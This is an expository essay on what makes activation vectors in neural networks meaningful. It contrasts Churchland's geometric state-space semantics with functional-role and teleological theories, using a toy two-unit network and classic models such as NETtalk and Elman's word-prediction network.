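# What makes vector representations in neural networks meaningful: geometry versus functional role

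## Activation vectors, and what it would take for one to mean something

An artificial neural network consists of many simple units that pass numbers to one another. Each input produces a level of activity in each unit. Any list of these levels, called an activation vector, gives the coordinates of a point in a space, at some distance and direction from other points. Researchers in machine learning, neuroscience and philosophy routinely call these vectors representations, and say that one stands for a cat and another for a plural noun.

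Researchers disagree about whether activation vectors represent anything, and about what would make one represent cats in particular. The dispute grew up around connectionism, the movement in cognitive science that tries to explain intellectual abilities with neural networks, and it continues among researchers who study the insides of language models. Very roughly, one side thinks a vector's meaning depends on where it lies relative to other vectors, and the other thinks it depends on what the network does with it.

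### Units, weights and layers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* gives the standard description of a neural network. Input units receive the information (each might receive the brightness of one pixel), output units hold the result, and one or more layers of hidden units lie between them. Each connection has a weight, a positive or negative number. A hidden unit multiplies each sending unit's activity by the connection's weight, adds the products, and applies an activation function to the sum. Many networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves the rest unchanged (ReLU(n) = max(0, n)). For example, a ReLU unit that receives an activity of 1 through a weight of 3 and an activity of 2 through a weight of −2 has a sum of 3 − 4 = −1, so its activity is 0.

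Engineers usually set the weights by training the network rather than choosing them by hand. In the most common kind of training, the weights start at random values. An algorithm then compares the network's outputs with the correct answers for many examples, and after each comparison it shifts every weight slightly to bring the outputs closer to the answers.

A layer's activation vector lists the activity level of each of its units when the network processes one input. Activation space has one dimension per unit, so each activation vector is a point in it. With two units the space is a plane, and with a thousand it is impossible to picture, but the formula for distance is the same. A layer's representational geometry consists of the distances, directions, clusters and curves that its activation vectors form for a set of inputs.

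Whole vectors matter because trained networks tend to spread what they have learned over many units. In NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to pronounce written English, vowels and consonants produced two different patterns of activity across the entire hidden layer. Analysis found no single hidden unit for either category.

### A network with two hidden units

A much smaller network is enough to show what is at issue. It takes pictures as input, has two hidden units with ReLU activation, and sorts the pictures into animals and everything else. Four pictures give these results:

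| Input | Activation vector | Output |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (2, 0) | animal |
| dog | (2, 1.2) | animal |
| car | (0, 2) | not animal |
| truck | (0, 3) | not animal |

The distance between two vectors is the square root of the sum of their squared differences on the two units. Cat and dog are 1.2 apart, and car and truck are 1 apart. Cat and car are √(4 + 4) ≈ 2.83 apart. Dog and car, the closest animal and machine, are √(4 + 0.64) ≈ 2.15 apart. Anyone who plotted the four points would see two clusters and guess that the network distinguishes animals from machines.

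The guess is right, but the network gets its answers from the readout, not by measuring distances. The readout is the later weights or components through which a network uses a layer's activations. Here it gives the first unit a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0, and the output is "animal" when the weighted total is at least 1. The total is 1 × 2 + 0 × 1.2 = 2 for the dog and 0 for the truck. On the plot, every point on or to the right of a vertical line at 1 produces "animal". A vector at (0.9, 0) would be 1.1 from the cat, closer than the dog is, but the output would be "not animal". A vector at (1, 50) would be about 50 from the cat, and the output would still be "animal".

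One can work all this out from the weights of a two-unit network, but not from billions of weights, so researchers rely on two tools. Harding defines both formally in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to recover some property from activation vectors and tested on vectors left out of the training. In the small network, a probe that receives only the second unit's activity could sort all four pictures correctly, because a cut-off at 1.6 puts cat and dog on one side and car and truck on the other. An intervention is a deliberate change to an activation during processing, made to see what changes downstream. Setting the first unit to 0 while the network processes the cat changes the output to "not animal", whereas setting the second unit to 3 changes nothing.

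### Vehicle and content

Philosophers distinguish the thing that represents from what it represents. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, calls these the vehicle and the content. When a line on a map shows the course of a river, the line is the vehicle and the river's course is the content.

Egan's *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* illustrates the distinction with an adding machine. The physical states that stand for 2 and 3 cause the machine to enter the state that stands for 5. The physical states do all the causing. An interpretation assigns a number to each state, and without it nobody could say whether the machine had added correctly. Content thus determines how things have to be for the representation to be accurate.

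Writing about neural networks often blurs the distinction between what a network represents and which part of the network represents it. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples from well-known work on image-recognition networks, where "feature" sometimes means a thing inside the network, joined to other features by weights, and sometimes a thing in the picture, such as a cat's whiskers. A researcher may need different methods to find the part and to find out what it represents.

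The vehicle can also be hard to identify. In the small network, it could be the dog's vector, the activity of the first unit, the cluster that holds cat and dog, or the whole region from the line at 1 rightward. Harding chooses the set of vectors that a layer produces across all the inputs of a task, reasoning that a single vector, like a single message in code, carries information only relative to some way of decoding it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Nicholas Shea proposes clusters and the relations between them.

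Two units can also represent something jointly when both are zero. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives the example of a ReLU network for a task about two shapes and two faces, in which the right answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. One hidden unit computes the first face's value minus the second's, another computes the reverse, and ReLU sets negative results to zero. With 1 for a smile and 0 for a frown, a mismatch gives (1, 0) or (0, 1) on these two units, and a match gives (0, 0). The zeros represent that the faces have the same expression only when the two units are taken together.

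### Room for error

If a vehicle's content determines when the vehicle is correct, it also determines when the vehicle is mistaken. Martínez lists room for misrepresentation among the constraints that theories of representation should respect, though this constraint is harder to meet than it sounds.

Suppose someone shows the small network a car under a shaggy brown cover, and the resulting vector is (1.1, 2). The first unit is above 1, so the network outputs "animal", which looks like an error. But if a state means whatever causes it, high activity in the first unit means "animal, or car under a shaggy cover", and the network has made no mistake. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) retells the philosopher Jerry Fodor's version, in which a horse in poor light sets off the brain state that dogs normally set off. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, after the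 "or" that enters the content. Causes also form chains, such as from the dog to the reflected light to the image on the retina, and causation alone does not determine which link is represented.

Measuring the correlation between states and their causes more exactly does not distinguish correct representations from incorrect ones. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) compares a person with normal sight to a person whose prism glasses flip the incoming image. The wearer reaches to the left for things on the right, and a natural explanation is that the wearer's visual system represents the locations incorrectly. Yet both people's visual states carry the same amount of information about where things are.

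Geiger and colleagues show that the same difficulty arises in a network whose workings can be inspected. Suppose their face-and-shape network has a slight defect, so that one mismatched pair puts the relevant units into the state that normally goes with a match, and the network gives a wrong answer. The units misrepresent the pair as matching if we describe the network with a simple algorithm that has no exception for that pair. But a more complicated algorithm that includes the exception fits the network perfectly, and under that algorithm the units are in the correct state. We can call this an error only if we prefer the simpler algorithm even though it fits less well. The paper offers two possible reasons for preferring it, neither of which is a fact about the units themselves. A larger system around the network may treat the answer as a mistake and correct it, or simpler descriptions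 may predict better in general.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects to using misrepresentation as a test because an inaccurate representation can still lead to success. For example, a driver who keeps to the highways does equally well with a map of Toronto that has the highways right and everything else wrong. The objection is fair against equating misrepresentation with failure at a task. But we still need conditions of accuracy, because the example works only if the map is wrong about the side streets.

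### Three questions that need separating

In *Untangling two questions about mental representation*, Ramsey (2016) argued that philosophers and cognitive researchers tend either to conflate the question of what makes something function as a representation with the question of what gives it its content, or to ignore the first question. Ramsey also argued that some theories that seem to be rivals address different questions. Neural networks raise a further question about explanation.

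*Does the state represent at all?* In machine learning, the standard for calling something a representation is often very low. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), a paper on the field that tries to explain how trained networks work, notes that some researchers apply the word to any intermediate pattern of activation. Baker and colleagues describe the corresponding broad conception, on which a heart rate represents excitement, and defend it as useful for studying a layer's mathematical properties. But it doesn't distinguish states that represent from states that don't. By this standard, the second unit of the small network represents whether a picture shows an animal, even though nothing downstream depends on that unit.

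Yetman proposes a more demanding set of jointly sufficient conditions: the state carries information about some feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. The second unit meets only the first condition. Yetman stays neutral on whether each condition is necessary, so failing the other three does not strictly rule the unit out, but it leaves little reason to count it as meaningful.

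*What fixes the content?* Even if the first unit represents something, it might represent that the picture shows an animal, or fur, or a thing without wheels. The four pictures fit all of these equally well. Egan gives the standard biological example, the state in a frog that triggers a tongue strike. Different philosophers have taken it to represent a fly, frog food, or a small dark moving thing. According to Landau and Keren, finding similar geometry in another system would not settle what the unit represents, because it shows only that both systems organise their inputs in a similar way.

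The output for the dog is "animal" because the first unit's activation is 2, its readout weight is 1 and the threshold is 1. This fully explains a single run without reference to animals. Egan holds that something similar is true in general. A finished computational theory specifies the function computed, the algorithm, and the reliable pairings between inner states and outside conditions, and it explains success and failure without appeal to content. Talk of content is a gloss that connects the mathematics with the ability the theorist set out to explain.

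Harding expects more from content. Saying that a network represents a property, in the relevant sense, supports the claim that it would have failed at the task without representing it. Geiger and colleagues point to new cases. If a child solves the matching task by comparing two judgments of sameness, the child should also solve it when arrows replace the faces. An explanation tied to the original inputs would give no reason to expect this. These views are probably closer than they look, since Egan's theory already includes the reliable pairings. The remaining dispute is whether calling such a pairing "content" explains anything more.

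There are three main positions on these questions. On the geometric position, whose best-known version is Paul Churchland's state-space semantics, a vector represents by having a place in activation space, its relations to other vectors fix its content, and the layout of the space explains what the network does. On the functional position, a state represents by having the right functional role, meaning what causes it and what it causes in later processing and output, and this role both fixes its content and explains the behaviour. On the combined position, a geometry represents when the network uses it, its content comes from a match between relations among the vectors and relations among things in the world, and explaining the behaviour requires citing both the match and its use.

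These views disagree about the car under the shaggy cover. Its vector, (1.1, 2), lies 1.1 from the uncovered car's vector and about 1.2 from the dog's. Someone who goes by nearness alone would say that the hidden layer represents it roughly correctly and the readout is at fault. But halving the scale of the second axis would make the dog the nearest neighbour without changing any output. Someone who goes by functional role would say that the state has the effects of an animal state, and so misrepresents a car as an animal. A defender of the combined position would first ask whether anything in the network uses nearness. Nothing here does, because the output depends only on the first unit's value, 1.1.

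## Meaning as position in activation space: Churchland's view

The four-picture network produced its answers without using nearness, but it was untrained and had only two hidden units, which allow little structure. Paul Churchland, a philosopher of mind and science, based his case for geometry on trained networks and on what researchers found when they grouped those networks' hidden vectors by distance.

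Churchland outlined an early form of state-space semantics in *Some Reductive Strategies in Cognitive Neurobiology* (1986) and defended a later form in *Neurophilosophy at Work*. The theory identifies a concept with a region of activation space. The vectors for dogs all fall within one region, with the prototypical dog at its centre of gravity and odd or doubtful dogs towards its edge. The closer together two vectors lie, the more similar their meanings. A concept gets its content from its region's distances to the other regions, so nobody could have the concept of a dog and no other concept. This makes the theory holistic, which is one of the labels Prinz (2012) gives it in *Empiricism and State Space Semantics*.

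On this view, thinking is the transformation of one vector into another. If **s** is a layer's activation vector and W is the matrix of weights leading to the next layer, the next vector is P(W**s**), where P is the activation function, applied to each unit. Churchland's 1986 illustration is a crab with two swivelling eyes and a jointed arm. When both eyes point at a piece of food, the two eye angles fix its location. To grab the food, the crab must convert that point in the plane of eye angles into a point in the plane of arm angles, which gives the positions of its shoulder and elbow. Nothing in this conversion resembles a sentence or a logical inference. Churchland suggested that a brain could manage it with two stacked sheets of cells. The upper sheet represents eye angles, and the lower one represents arm angles and is stretched so that each eye position lies directly above the arm position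 that reaches the same spot.

### NETtalk

In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) trained NETtalk to turn letters into phonemes, the elementary sounds of speech. The network receives seven letters at a time and is trained to produce the sound of the middle one. Each of the seven positions has 29 input units, one for each letter of the alphabet and three for punctuation and word boundaries, for 203 in all. The standard version has 80 hidden units, 26 output units and 18,629 weights. Most of the output units represent features of articulation, such as voicing or vowel height, and the rest mark stress and syllable boundaries.

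NETtalk's units use a smooth activation function, P(E) = 1/(1 + e^−E), where E is the weighted sum of the unit's inputs. The unit's output is close to 0 when E is very negative and close to 1 when E is large. The weights started between −0.3 and 0.3, and the back-propagation algorithm adjusted them after each word.

The network got 95% of phonemes right after 50 passes through 1,024 words of a child's informal speech. It then got 78% right on the next 439 words from the same child, without further training. A version with 120 hidden units reached 98% on the 1,000 most common English words, and 77% when Sejnowski and Rosenberg tried it on a dictionary of 20,012 words. In a later, unpublished run described in the dataset's notes on ibiblio, a network with an eleven-letter window trained on 18,000 words and got 92% of the phonemes right in 2,000 new words.

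The network could not have done this by memorising. Sejnowski and Rosenberg estimated that its weights hold about 80,000 bits of information, while storing the dictionary takes nearly 2,000,000. To find out what the network had learned instead, they averaged the hidden vectors for each of the 79 letter-sound pairings and grouped the averages by distance in the 80-dimensional space. The deepest division separated all the vowels from all the consonants. The vowels then divided mostly by letter, and the consonants more by similarity of sound. Two more networks, trained from different random starting weights, produced nearly the same hierarchy.

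This is good evidence that training produces an orderly space, with some qualifications. The averages reveal little about how widely individual vectors scatter. The researchers had also chosen output codes in which vowels already resemble one another, so the network did not find that resemblance unaided. A network with no hidden layer got 82% on the common words, so much of the task needs no learned hidden space. Most hidden units took part in several regularities, but one responded only to vowels. The vowel distinction therefore did not depend entirely on the pattern across the layer, though summaries of NETtalk tend to suggest that it did.

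### Mines and rocks

Churchland's other favourite example was a network that sorts sonar echoes, which Paul Gorman and Terrence Sejnowski described in 1988 in *Analysis of Hidden Units in a Layered Network Trained to Classify Sonar Targets*. The network had to distinguish a metal cylinder on a sandy seabed, which stood in for a mine, from a rock of similar shape. Each echo entered the network as 60 numbers giving the energy in different frequency bands. There were 208 echoes, 111 from the cylinder and 97 from the rock, taken from various angles.

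Networks with 12 hidden units correctly classified about 90% of unseen echoes when the training set covered all the angles, and about 85% when Gorman and Sejnowski divided the echoes at random. Networks without a hidden layer classified 73% and 77% correctly. The hidden layer clearly improved accuracy, though the sample is small.

In *A Neurocomputational Perspective* (1989), Churchland described the result of training as a partition of the hidden activation space. Mine echoes produce vectors on one side of a boundary and rock echoes produce vectors on the other. The vectors for a prototypical mine and a prototypical rock lie well inside their respective regions. No single frequency band distinguishes mines from rocks, and nobody gave the network a definition of a mine. Churchland thought the network had a concept of a mine because it had a region that grouped together the vectors for mine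 echoes, even though those echoes had little in common on the surface.

### Elman's word-prediction network

*Finding Structure in Time* (1990), by the psychologist Jeffrey Elman, provides probably the best early evidence for learned geometry, because the inputs contain no similarities between words for the network to copy. The network receives a sentence one word at a time and has to predict the next word. Each word has its own input unit, which is 1 when that word appears and 0 otherwise, so any two words are exactly √2 apart at the input, whether they are "cat" and "dog" or "cat" and "break". The network also has context units, which hold a copy of the hidden vector from the previous step, so each new hidden vector depends on the current word and on what came before it.

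Elman trained a network with 150 hidden units on 10,000 sentences of two or three words, using a vocabulary of 29 words. When he averaged the hidden vectors for each word, the averages formed a hierarchy. As Elman (1991) summarises in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, nouns lay apart from verbs, animate nouns from inanimate ones, and humans from animals. Nobody had labelled any word as a noun or as animate. Elman then replaced "man" with a new word, "zog", throughout the sentences and ran the network without retraining it. The average vector for "zog" had the same position relative to the other words as the one for "man" had.

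The distances must come from which words appear near each other, since the network received no other information. That makes it hard to say what the clusters mean. The region for animals might represent animals, or it might represent words that can come before "eat" and after "chase", since the clustering fits both descriptions.

The noun "window" is the object in "The boy broke the window" and the subject in "The window broke". In 1991, Elman trained a similar network on sentences with embedded clauses, using a vocabulary of 23 items, and found that the hidden vectors reflected such grammatical relations as well as the word itself. A word therefore corresponds to a region with internal structure rather than a fixed point, and a sentence traces a path from region to region. Churchland accordingly holds that trajectories can be concepts, as can points and regions.

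### What the geometry is supposed to explain

A network generalises to a new input if the input's hidden vector falls near familiar ones, because nearby vectors have similar effects. If a readout takes a weighted sum with weights **w**, its totals for two hidden vectors **a** and **b** differ by at most |**w**| × |**a** − **b**|, the length of **w** times the distance between the vectors. In the four-picture network, **w** is (1, 0), which has length 1. The cat at (2, 0) and the vector at (0.9, 0) are 1.1 apart, and their totals, 2 and 0.9, differ by 1.1, the maximum possible for that distance. So nearness does limit how differently the network can treat two inputs, but the limit also depends on the readout weights, and vectors far apart can still have exactly the same effect.

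Churchland's main example of graded similarity is a face-recognition network built by Garrison Cottrell, with 4,096 input pixels (64 × 64) and 80 hidden units. Female and male faces occupy different parts of the hidden space. Similar faces lie close together, and faces that are hard to classify lie near the boundary.

The same networks offer an account of what psychologists call category effects. People judge two items within a familiar category to be more alike than two items on either side of its boundary, even when the physical difference is the same. Take one hidden unit with an input weight of 20 and a threshold that subtracts 10, and feed it four evenly spaced inputs:

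| Input | Weighted sum | Activity | Distance from previous activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −6 | 0.002 | |
| 0.4 | −2 | 0.119 | 0.117 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0.881 | 0.762 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0.998 | 0.117 |

The middle step is now more than six times as long as the other two. Training that sharpens a distinction tends to stretch the space around it and compress the space on either side, so the geometry explains the human pattern without any extra assumption.

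People are faster and more confident in calling a robin a bird than in calling a penguin one. On Churchland's account, this is because the robin's vector lies nearer the centre of the bird region. A network can form a prototype without being trained on a perfect instance, because many imperfect instances are enough to shape the region around it.

This explanation is weaker than it looks, because in a network like the sonar one, an output unit's weighted sum depends on how far a vector lies beyond the boundary, and can keep growing after the vector has passed the centre of the cluster. Suppose that along some direction the boundary is at 0.5 and the average mine is at 0.8. An echo at 0.95 is less typical than one at 0.8, yet it gets a stronger "mine" response. Activities can't exceed 1, and many clusters are close to that limit, so the discrepancy may often be small. Still, explaining human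 judgments by nearness to a prototype requires showing that something downstream responds to that nearness.

When an input drives the hidden layer into a region of activation space, Churchland regards the resulting vector as a recognition, which can include more than the input contained. In one test of Cottrell's network, a grey bar covered 20% of a photograph of a woman named Mary, including her eyes. The network still identified her, and her hidden vector, when decompressed into a picture, showed a whole face with roughly the right eyes. Each hidden unit responds to a pattern spread over the entire image, so the bar removes only part of each unit's input, and the vector stays close to its usual position. The test supports Churchland's claim that the layer holds more information about Mary's face than a label. But the restored eyes appear only when further weights turn the vector's 80 numbers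 back into pixels, so the demonstration depends on this readout as much as on the vector's position.

Churchland extended the idea to explanation in science and everyday life. On his account, people understand why something happened by activating a suitable prototype, such as the typical course of an infection or a typical quarrel, and the prototype then fills in what they have not observed. He thought that treating explanation as deduction from general laws, as philosophers often had, fitted badly with how fast people understand things and how seldom they can state the laws. McCauley notes in *Brainwork*, a review of the 1989 book, that many of Churchland's treatments of such topics depend on this prototype activation model.

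### From meaningful axes to relative position

A point's position can mean its location relative to the axes of its space or relative to other points, and Churchland changed his mind about which of these matters for meaning.

In the 1986 version, the axes themselves have meanings. One of the crab's axes, for example, is the angle of its left eye. Similarly, Churchland treated a taste as a point whose coordinates are the activity levels of the different kinds of taste receptor. His 1995 book, *The Engine of Reason, the Seat of the Soul*, has a drawing of a space for faces with axes for nose width, eye separation and mouth fullness. Fodor and Lepore (1999) explain in *All at Sea in Semantic Space* that placing a face at a point on the nose-width axis represents its nose as that wide. The coordinates specify what is represented, provided that something else has given the axes their meanings.

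The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors developed this picture into a theory in *Conceptual Spaces* (2000). The axes are quality dimensions, such as weight, temperature, pitch and the dimensions of colour. Objects are points and concepts are regions, as they are for Churchland, but Gärdenfors adds that a natural region should be convex, meaning that anything between two members of the category also belongs to it. If two shades both count as red, so does every shade on the straight line between them. Prototypes give a reason to expect this, because assigning every point to its nearest prototype, by ordinary straight-line distance, always produces convex regions. Gärdenfors intended the theory as a level of description between symbols and neural networks, so it does not require any unit in a network to correspond to a dimension. It also starts with dimensions that have already been interpreted, which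 a trained hidden layer does not provide.

Cottrell's face network is hard to describe using labelled axes, because none of its 80 hidden units measures a single feature such as a nose. The input pattern that most excites a unit is a blurred, vaguely face-like image covering the whole picture, and the network can recognise faces without being able to pick out an isolated nose or mouth. In *Neurophilosophy at Work*, Churchland insists that the drawing with labelled axes was always meant as an introduction for beginners, and he contrasts it with what real networks do. That may be right about the faces, but the sensory spaces he described in 1986 do have meaningful axes, so the later theory is a real change at least for them.

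Churchland presented the second version in a 1998 article, *Conceptual Similarity across Neural and Sensory Diversity*. Fodor and Lepore had objected that two people's spaces are unlikely to share the same axes. Churchland replied by citing an experiment in Laakso and Cottrell's *How Can I Know What You Think?* (1998) on networks with different axes but largely similar distances between points. In this version, a point's content depends on its position relative to other contentful points, rather than to the axes, and on its causal relations to stable features of the environment.

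The 1998 version no longer relies on geometry alone. The distances in a colour-sorting network can show that one point lies between two others and closer to the first, but not that the first is red. In Laakso and Cottrell's comparison, each point got its label from the colour that had produced it. What produces a state is half of its functional role, so this version combines geometry with the causal half of the rival theory and leaves out only the state's effects. Fodor and Lepore soon asked why, if causes fix some contents, they should not fix all of them.

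In *Neurophilosophy at Work*, Churchland responded by dropping causes from the account. On this third version, two networks share a set of concepts if the shapes formed by their prototype points match, which one can check without any labels. Churchland compares the shapes to two printouts of an architect's drawing, which are the same picture because their lines have the same lengths and arrangement, even if nobody builds the house.

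Churchland also argues against theories that give "sock" its meaning through a causal link with socks, because he denies that there is a direct link. There is no law of nature about socks. They come in many shapes and affect the eye in many ways, and mittens and tea cosies affect it in much the same ways. A child or a network learns to respond reliably to socks only by acquiring a space in which socks, shoes and mittens occupy different regions, so the causal link depends on that space.

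Churchland explains convincingly how the link arises, but the conclusions he draws from it are less convincing. A telescope needs a properly shaped lens to form an image of Saturn, but the image is of Saturn because the light came from there. Similarly, a network could need a learned space to detect socks even if that space isn't what makes any of its states about socks.

### Activation spaces as maps

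If causal links don't give the activation space its meaning, something else has to connect it with the world. Churchland proposes that the space relates to the world as a map relates to its territory. A satellite navigation system stores a street map and shows the car's current position on it. The satellite link moves the marker, but it doesn't make the stored data a map of the city. The data would still be a map if the link failed, and would work as well with beacons buried in the road. The link also doesn't determine what kind of map it is, because the same signal could move a marker over a plan of the sewers. In a neural network, the enduring arrangement of prototypes corresponds to the map, and the current activation vector corresponds to the marker.

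The map analogy allows for two kinds of error. The map can be wrong about the streets, or the marker can be in the wrong place on an accurate map. A network would make the second kind of error if it represented the categories of cars and animals accurately but placed a car with a shaggy covering among the animals.

*Plato's Camera* (2012), Churchland's last major statement of the view, extends the analogy to the whole brain. Stein's *The View from Vector Space* (2014) quotes the book's image of a ladder that starts at the sense organs. Each rung is a population of neurons with its own space, categories and similarity relations, and perception transforms a vector at each rung into a vector at the next. Each space is a map of an abstract domain, such as the range of possible human faces, and has as many dimensions as the population has neurons.

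A former doctoral student of Churchland's applies the account to language models in *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now*, on Philosophy News. Critics often say that these models only imitate understanding because they lack a model of the world. If Churchland is right, the activation space is itself the world model, and reasoning is the transformation of vectors within it. The essay acknowledges that a map learned from text is first a map of language and captures the world only second-hand. Its argument assumes that the map theory of content is correct.

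The main difficulty for that theory is that a map can fit more than one territory. The distances between four villages, in kilometres, could exactly match the distances between the vectors of the four-picture network. The four points would then map the villages as accurately as they map the pictures. Churchland could reply that a trained space has hundreds of irregularly placed points, so an accidental match with an unrelated domain is very unlikely. But if two domains did match, the distances wouldn't determine which one the map represents. The natural answer is that it represents the pictures, because the network acquired its layout from encounters with pictures and uses it to classify them. That answer depends on what produces the vectors and what the network does with them.

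## Meaning as functional role: what produces a state and what uses it

Many philosophers think that what a state represents depends only on what produces it and what the system does with it. In their view, a vector's distances from other vectors add nothing to what it represents once we know these causes and uses. They disagree about which causes and effects matter. Some look at how a state relates to the system's other states, and others at the job that evolution, learning or a designer gave it.

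The four-picture network shows why they find geometry insufficient. The distance between its cat and dog vectors comes entirely from the second hidden unit, which the readout does not use. The network therefore gives the same output for cats and dogs, and would still do so if that unit put their vectors 50 apart.

Suppose an engineer adds a second output that weights the two hidden units by 2 and 1 and responds when the total is at least 5. The totals are 4 for the cat, 5.2 for the dog, 2 for the car and 3 for the truck, so the new output responds only to the dog. The network can now distinguish dogs from cats, but the geometry of its hidden layer can't explain the change, because the hidden vectors and the distances between them are the same as before.

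A follower of Churchland could reply that the layer represented the difference between cats and dogs all along, and that the network has only now begun to use it. This reply is consistent and fits the broad sense of "representation" common in machine learning. But it implies that the content played no role in the original network, where nothing depended on that difference.

### Roles among states

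Conceptual role semantics is the version of functional role theory most closely tied to thought and inference. Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, describes a conceptual role as a causal role with most of the causes and effects left out. Herring interact with other animals in many ways, but their culinary role includes only what bears on human dining. A thought's conceptual role likewise includes only what bears on inference, decisions and the like. Block (1998), in *Semantics, conceptual role*, gives the example that happy thoughts might strengthen the immune system, which would not be part of their meaning. The role also includes effects the thought would have had in other circumstances.

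According to Block, an inner symbol, such as an arrow linking "Felix is a cat" to "Felix is an animal", means "if ... then" provided that the system handles it in certain ways. When the system accepts that Felix is a cat, it tends to accept that Felix is an animal. When it accepts that Felix is not an animal, it tends to reject that Felix is a cat. To find out whether Felix is an animal, it tends to check whether Felix is a cat. The arrow's shape makes no difference. Scientific terms seem to work in a similar way. Students of mechanics learn "force", "mass" and "momentum" by learning to solve problems with them, because the terms have no definitions in other words.

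Block's conceptual roles extend no further than the body's surface, and a thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam suggests that such roles can't be the whole of meaning. In it, a planet is just like Earth except that its lakes hold XYZ, a different substance that looks and tastes like water. Someone on that planet who was a physical duplicate of a person on Earth would have inner states with the same roles, but would use "water" to refer to XYZ. Block therefore adds a second factor to meaning, a relation between inner states and the things they refer to.

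Harman (1987), in *(Nonsolipsistic) Conceptual Role Semantics*, rejects this division and counts relations to the world as part of a concept's role from the start. The concept of green, for example, is of a fairly lasting characteristic of objects, which people use to keep track of things and to recognise unripe fruit. Harman takes the relevant use of symbols to be calculation rather than communication, so someone adding a column of figures is already using the numerals in the relevant way before telling anyone the total. In the four-picture network, Block's kind of role would run from the input numbers to the output numbers, while Harman's would run from the animals in front of the camera to whatever people do with the labels.

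### What a state is for

If a state's role includes everything the state does, nothing it does can count as a mistake. When cars under shaggy covers reliably drive the first hidden unit above 1, responding to such cars is part of the unit's role. The same problem arises for inference. Someone disposed to answer 5 when asked for 57 + 65 might be adding badly or might mean something other than addition by "+", and a description of the person's dispositions could be the same in both cases.

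Teleological theories try to solve this with a different notion of function. A pineal gland, for example, has the function of secreting melatonin even if damage prevents it from doing so (*Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2004). Most defenders of these theories explain a thing's function by its history. A thing's proper function, in Millikan's term, is roughly something its ancestors did that helps explain why it exists. The definition covers learned behaviours, words and tools as well as organs.

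The philosopher Fred Dretske applied this idea to information. He said that a state indicates a condition if the condition holds and, given suitable background circumstances, is certain to hold whenever the state occurs. A state therefore can't indicate something false, and since representations can be wrong, indicating isn't enough for representing. A state represents what it has the function of indicating, and like the damaged gland, it can have that function and fail to perform it.

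Ruth Millikan emphasised the consumer, meaning whatever responds to the representation. In *Teleosemantics*, the philosopher David Papineau illustrates her theory with vervet monkeys, which run up into trees when they hear one alarm call, look up when they hear another and look down when they hear a third. The call that makes them look up represents an eagle because looking up helps a monkey survive when there is an eagle. The call would represent an eagle even if most such calls were false alarms, because the circumstances that give a thing its function can be rare. For example, the function of sperm is to fertilise an egg, though very few meet one.

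Dretske's and Millikan's theories can differ on what a frog's visual state represents when the frog snaps at a fly. On Dretske's theory, the state most naturally represents a small dark moving thing, because that is what the frog's visual system can detect, while on Millikan's it represents food, because food has to be there for the snapping to benefit the frog.

Suppose someone had trained the four-picture network instead of writing down its weights. Training would have kept the first unit's weights because they helped sort the pictures. That could give the unit the function of responding to animals or to shaggy surfaces, since either would have worked for the training pictures. The consumer determines that the function is to respond to animals, because the label "animal" is correct only when there is an animal. The unit therefore misrepresents the car under the shaggy cover, even if such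 cars reliably activate it.

Back-propagation corrects a hidden unit's incoming weights in proportion to its outgoing weight. So while the second unit's outgoing weight stays at 0, its incoming weights get no correction, and training does nothing to produce or preserve its separation of cats from dogs. The separation is an accident, so on a teleological theory it has no content.

Landau and Keren apply these theories to large trained models. They challenge the claim that such models are converging on one representation of reality, for which the main evidence is that different models represent the same inputs as similar. They argue that what a state represents depends both on what caused it and on the later parts of the system that use it. Anyone who says that a model represents something should therefore identify the parts that carry the content, explain how these contribute to success and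 failure at a task, and trace their causal role in the processing. Showing that two models have similar geometry doesn't meet any of these requirements. For example, the four-picture network and the version with the extra output have identical hidden geometries, but the second unit is used in only one of them.

Landau and Keren also doubt that it makes sense to ask about content apart from any particular task. This is a difficulty for models with many uses. Baker and colleagues point out that the texture of a maze's walls is useful to a rat if its task is to find food and it could climb out, but not if its task is to follow the corridors. Similarly, we can describe a language model's task as predicting text, answering questions or pleasing the people who rate its answers. Consumer-based theories might assign different contents to the same state depending on the description, and they need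 a principled way to choose one.

### Representing and merely causing

Ramsey raised a more basic challenge in a 2007 book on representation in cognitive science. Richmond's *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?* explains that Ramsey requires a representation to satisfy a "job description". The state must do something in the system that makes it a representation rather than one more link in a causal chain. Ramsey's example of a mere link is the firing pin of a gun. Pulling the trigger moves the pin, which fires the round, but we gain nothing by saying that the pin represents the trigger.

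The first hidden unit looks uncomfortably like a firing pin. Animals raise its activity, and its activity produces the label. Appealing to the unit's function doesn't obviously set it apart, because a firing pin has a function too. A designer put the pin there to respond to the trigger, and it can fail to do so.

Poldrack (2020) replies in *The physics of representation* that the states inside brains and trained networks do satisfy the job description. A greyscale photograph of Poldrack's cat has 1,434 × 1,076 pixels, each with 256 possible levels, so there are 256 to the power of 1,542,984 possible pictures of that size. No system could store a separate response to each. Poldrack concludes that anything that behaves intelligently must have internal states that reflect the structure of the world. The argument is persuasive about what such systems need, but it less clearly answers Ramsey,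 because a state can reflect the structure of something, and be useful for that reason, without representing it. For example, a key works because its notches match the inside of a lock, but the notches don't represent the lock.

A better candidate is a state that a system can use when the thing in question is absent. Baker and colleagues mention place cells, neurons that are normally active when an animal is in a particular location. A mouse's place cells sometimes fire in an order that matches a path it has never taken through a maze, which could help it plan. Nothing on the path causes this activity, so the cells aren't relaying a signal from it. The four-picture network has no states like this, but a system that plans might have many.

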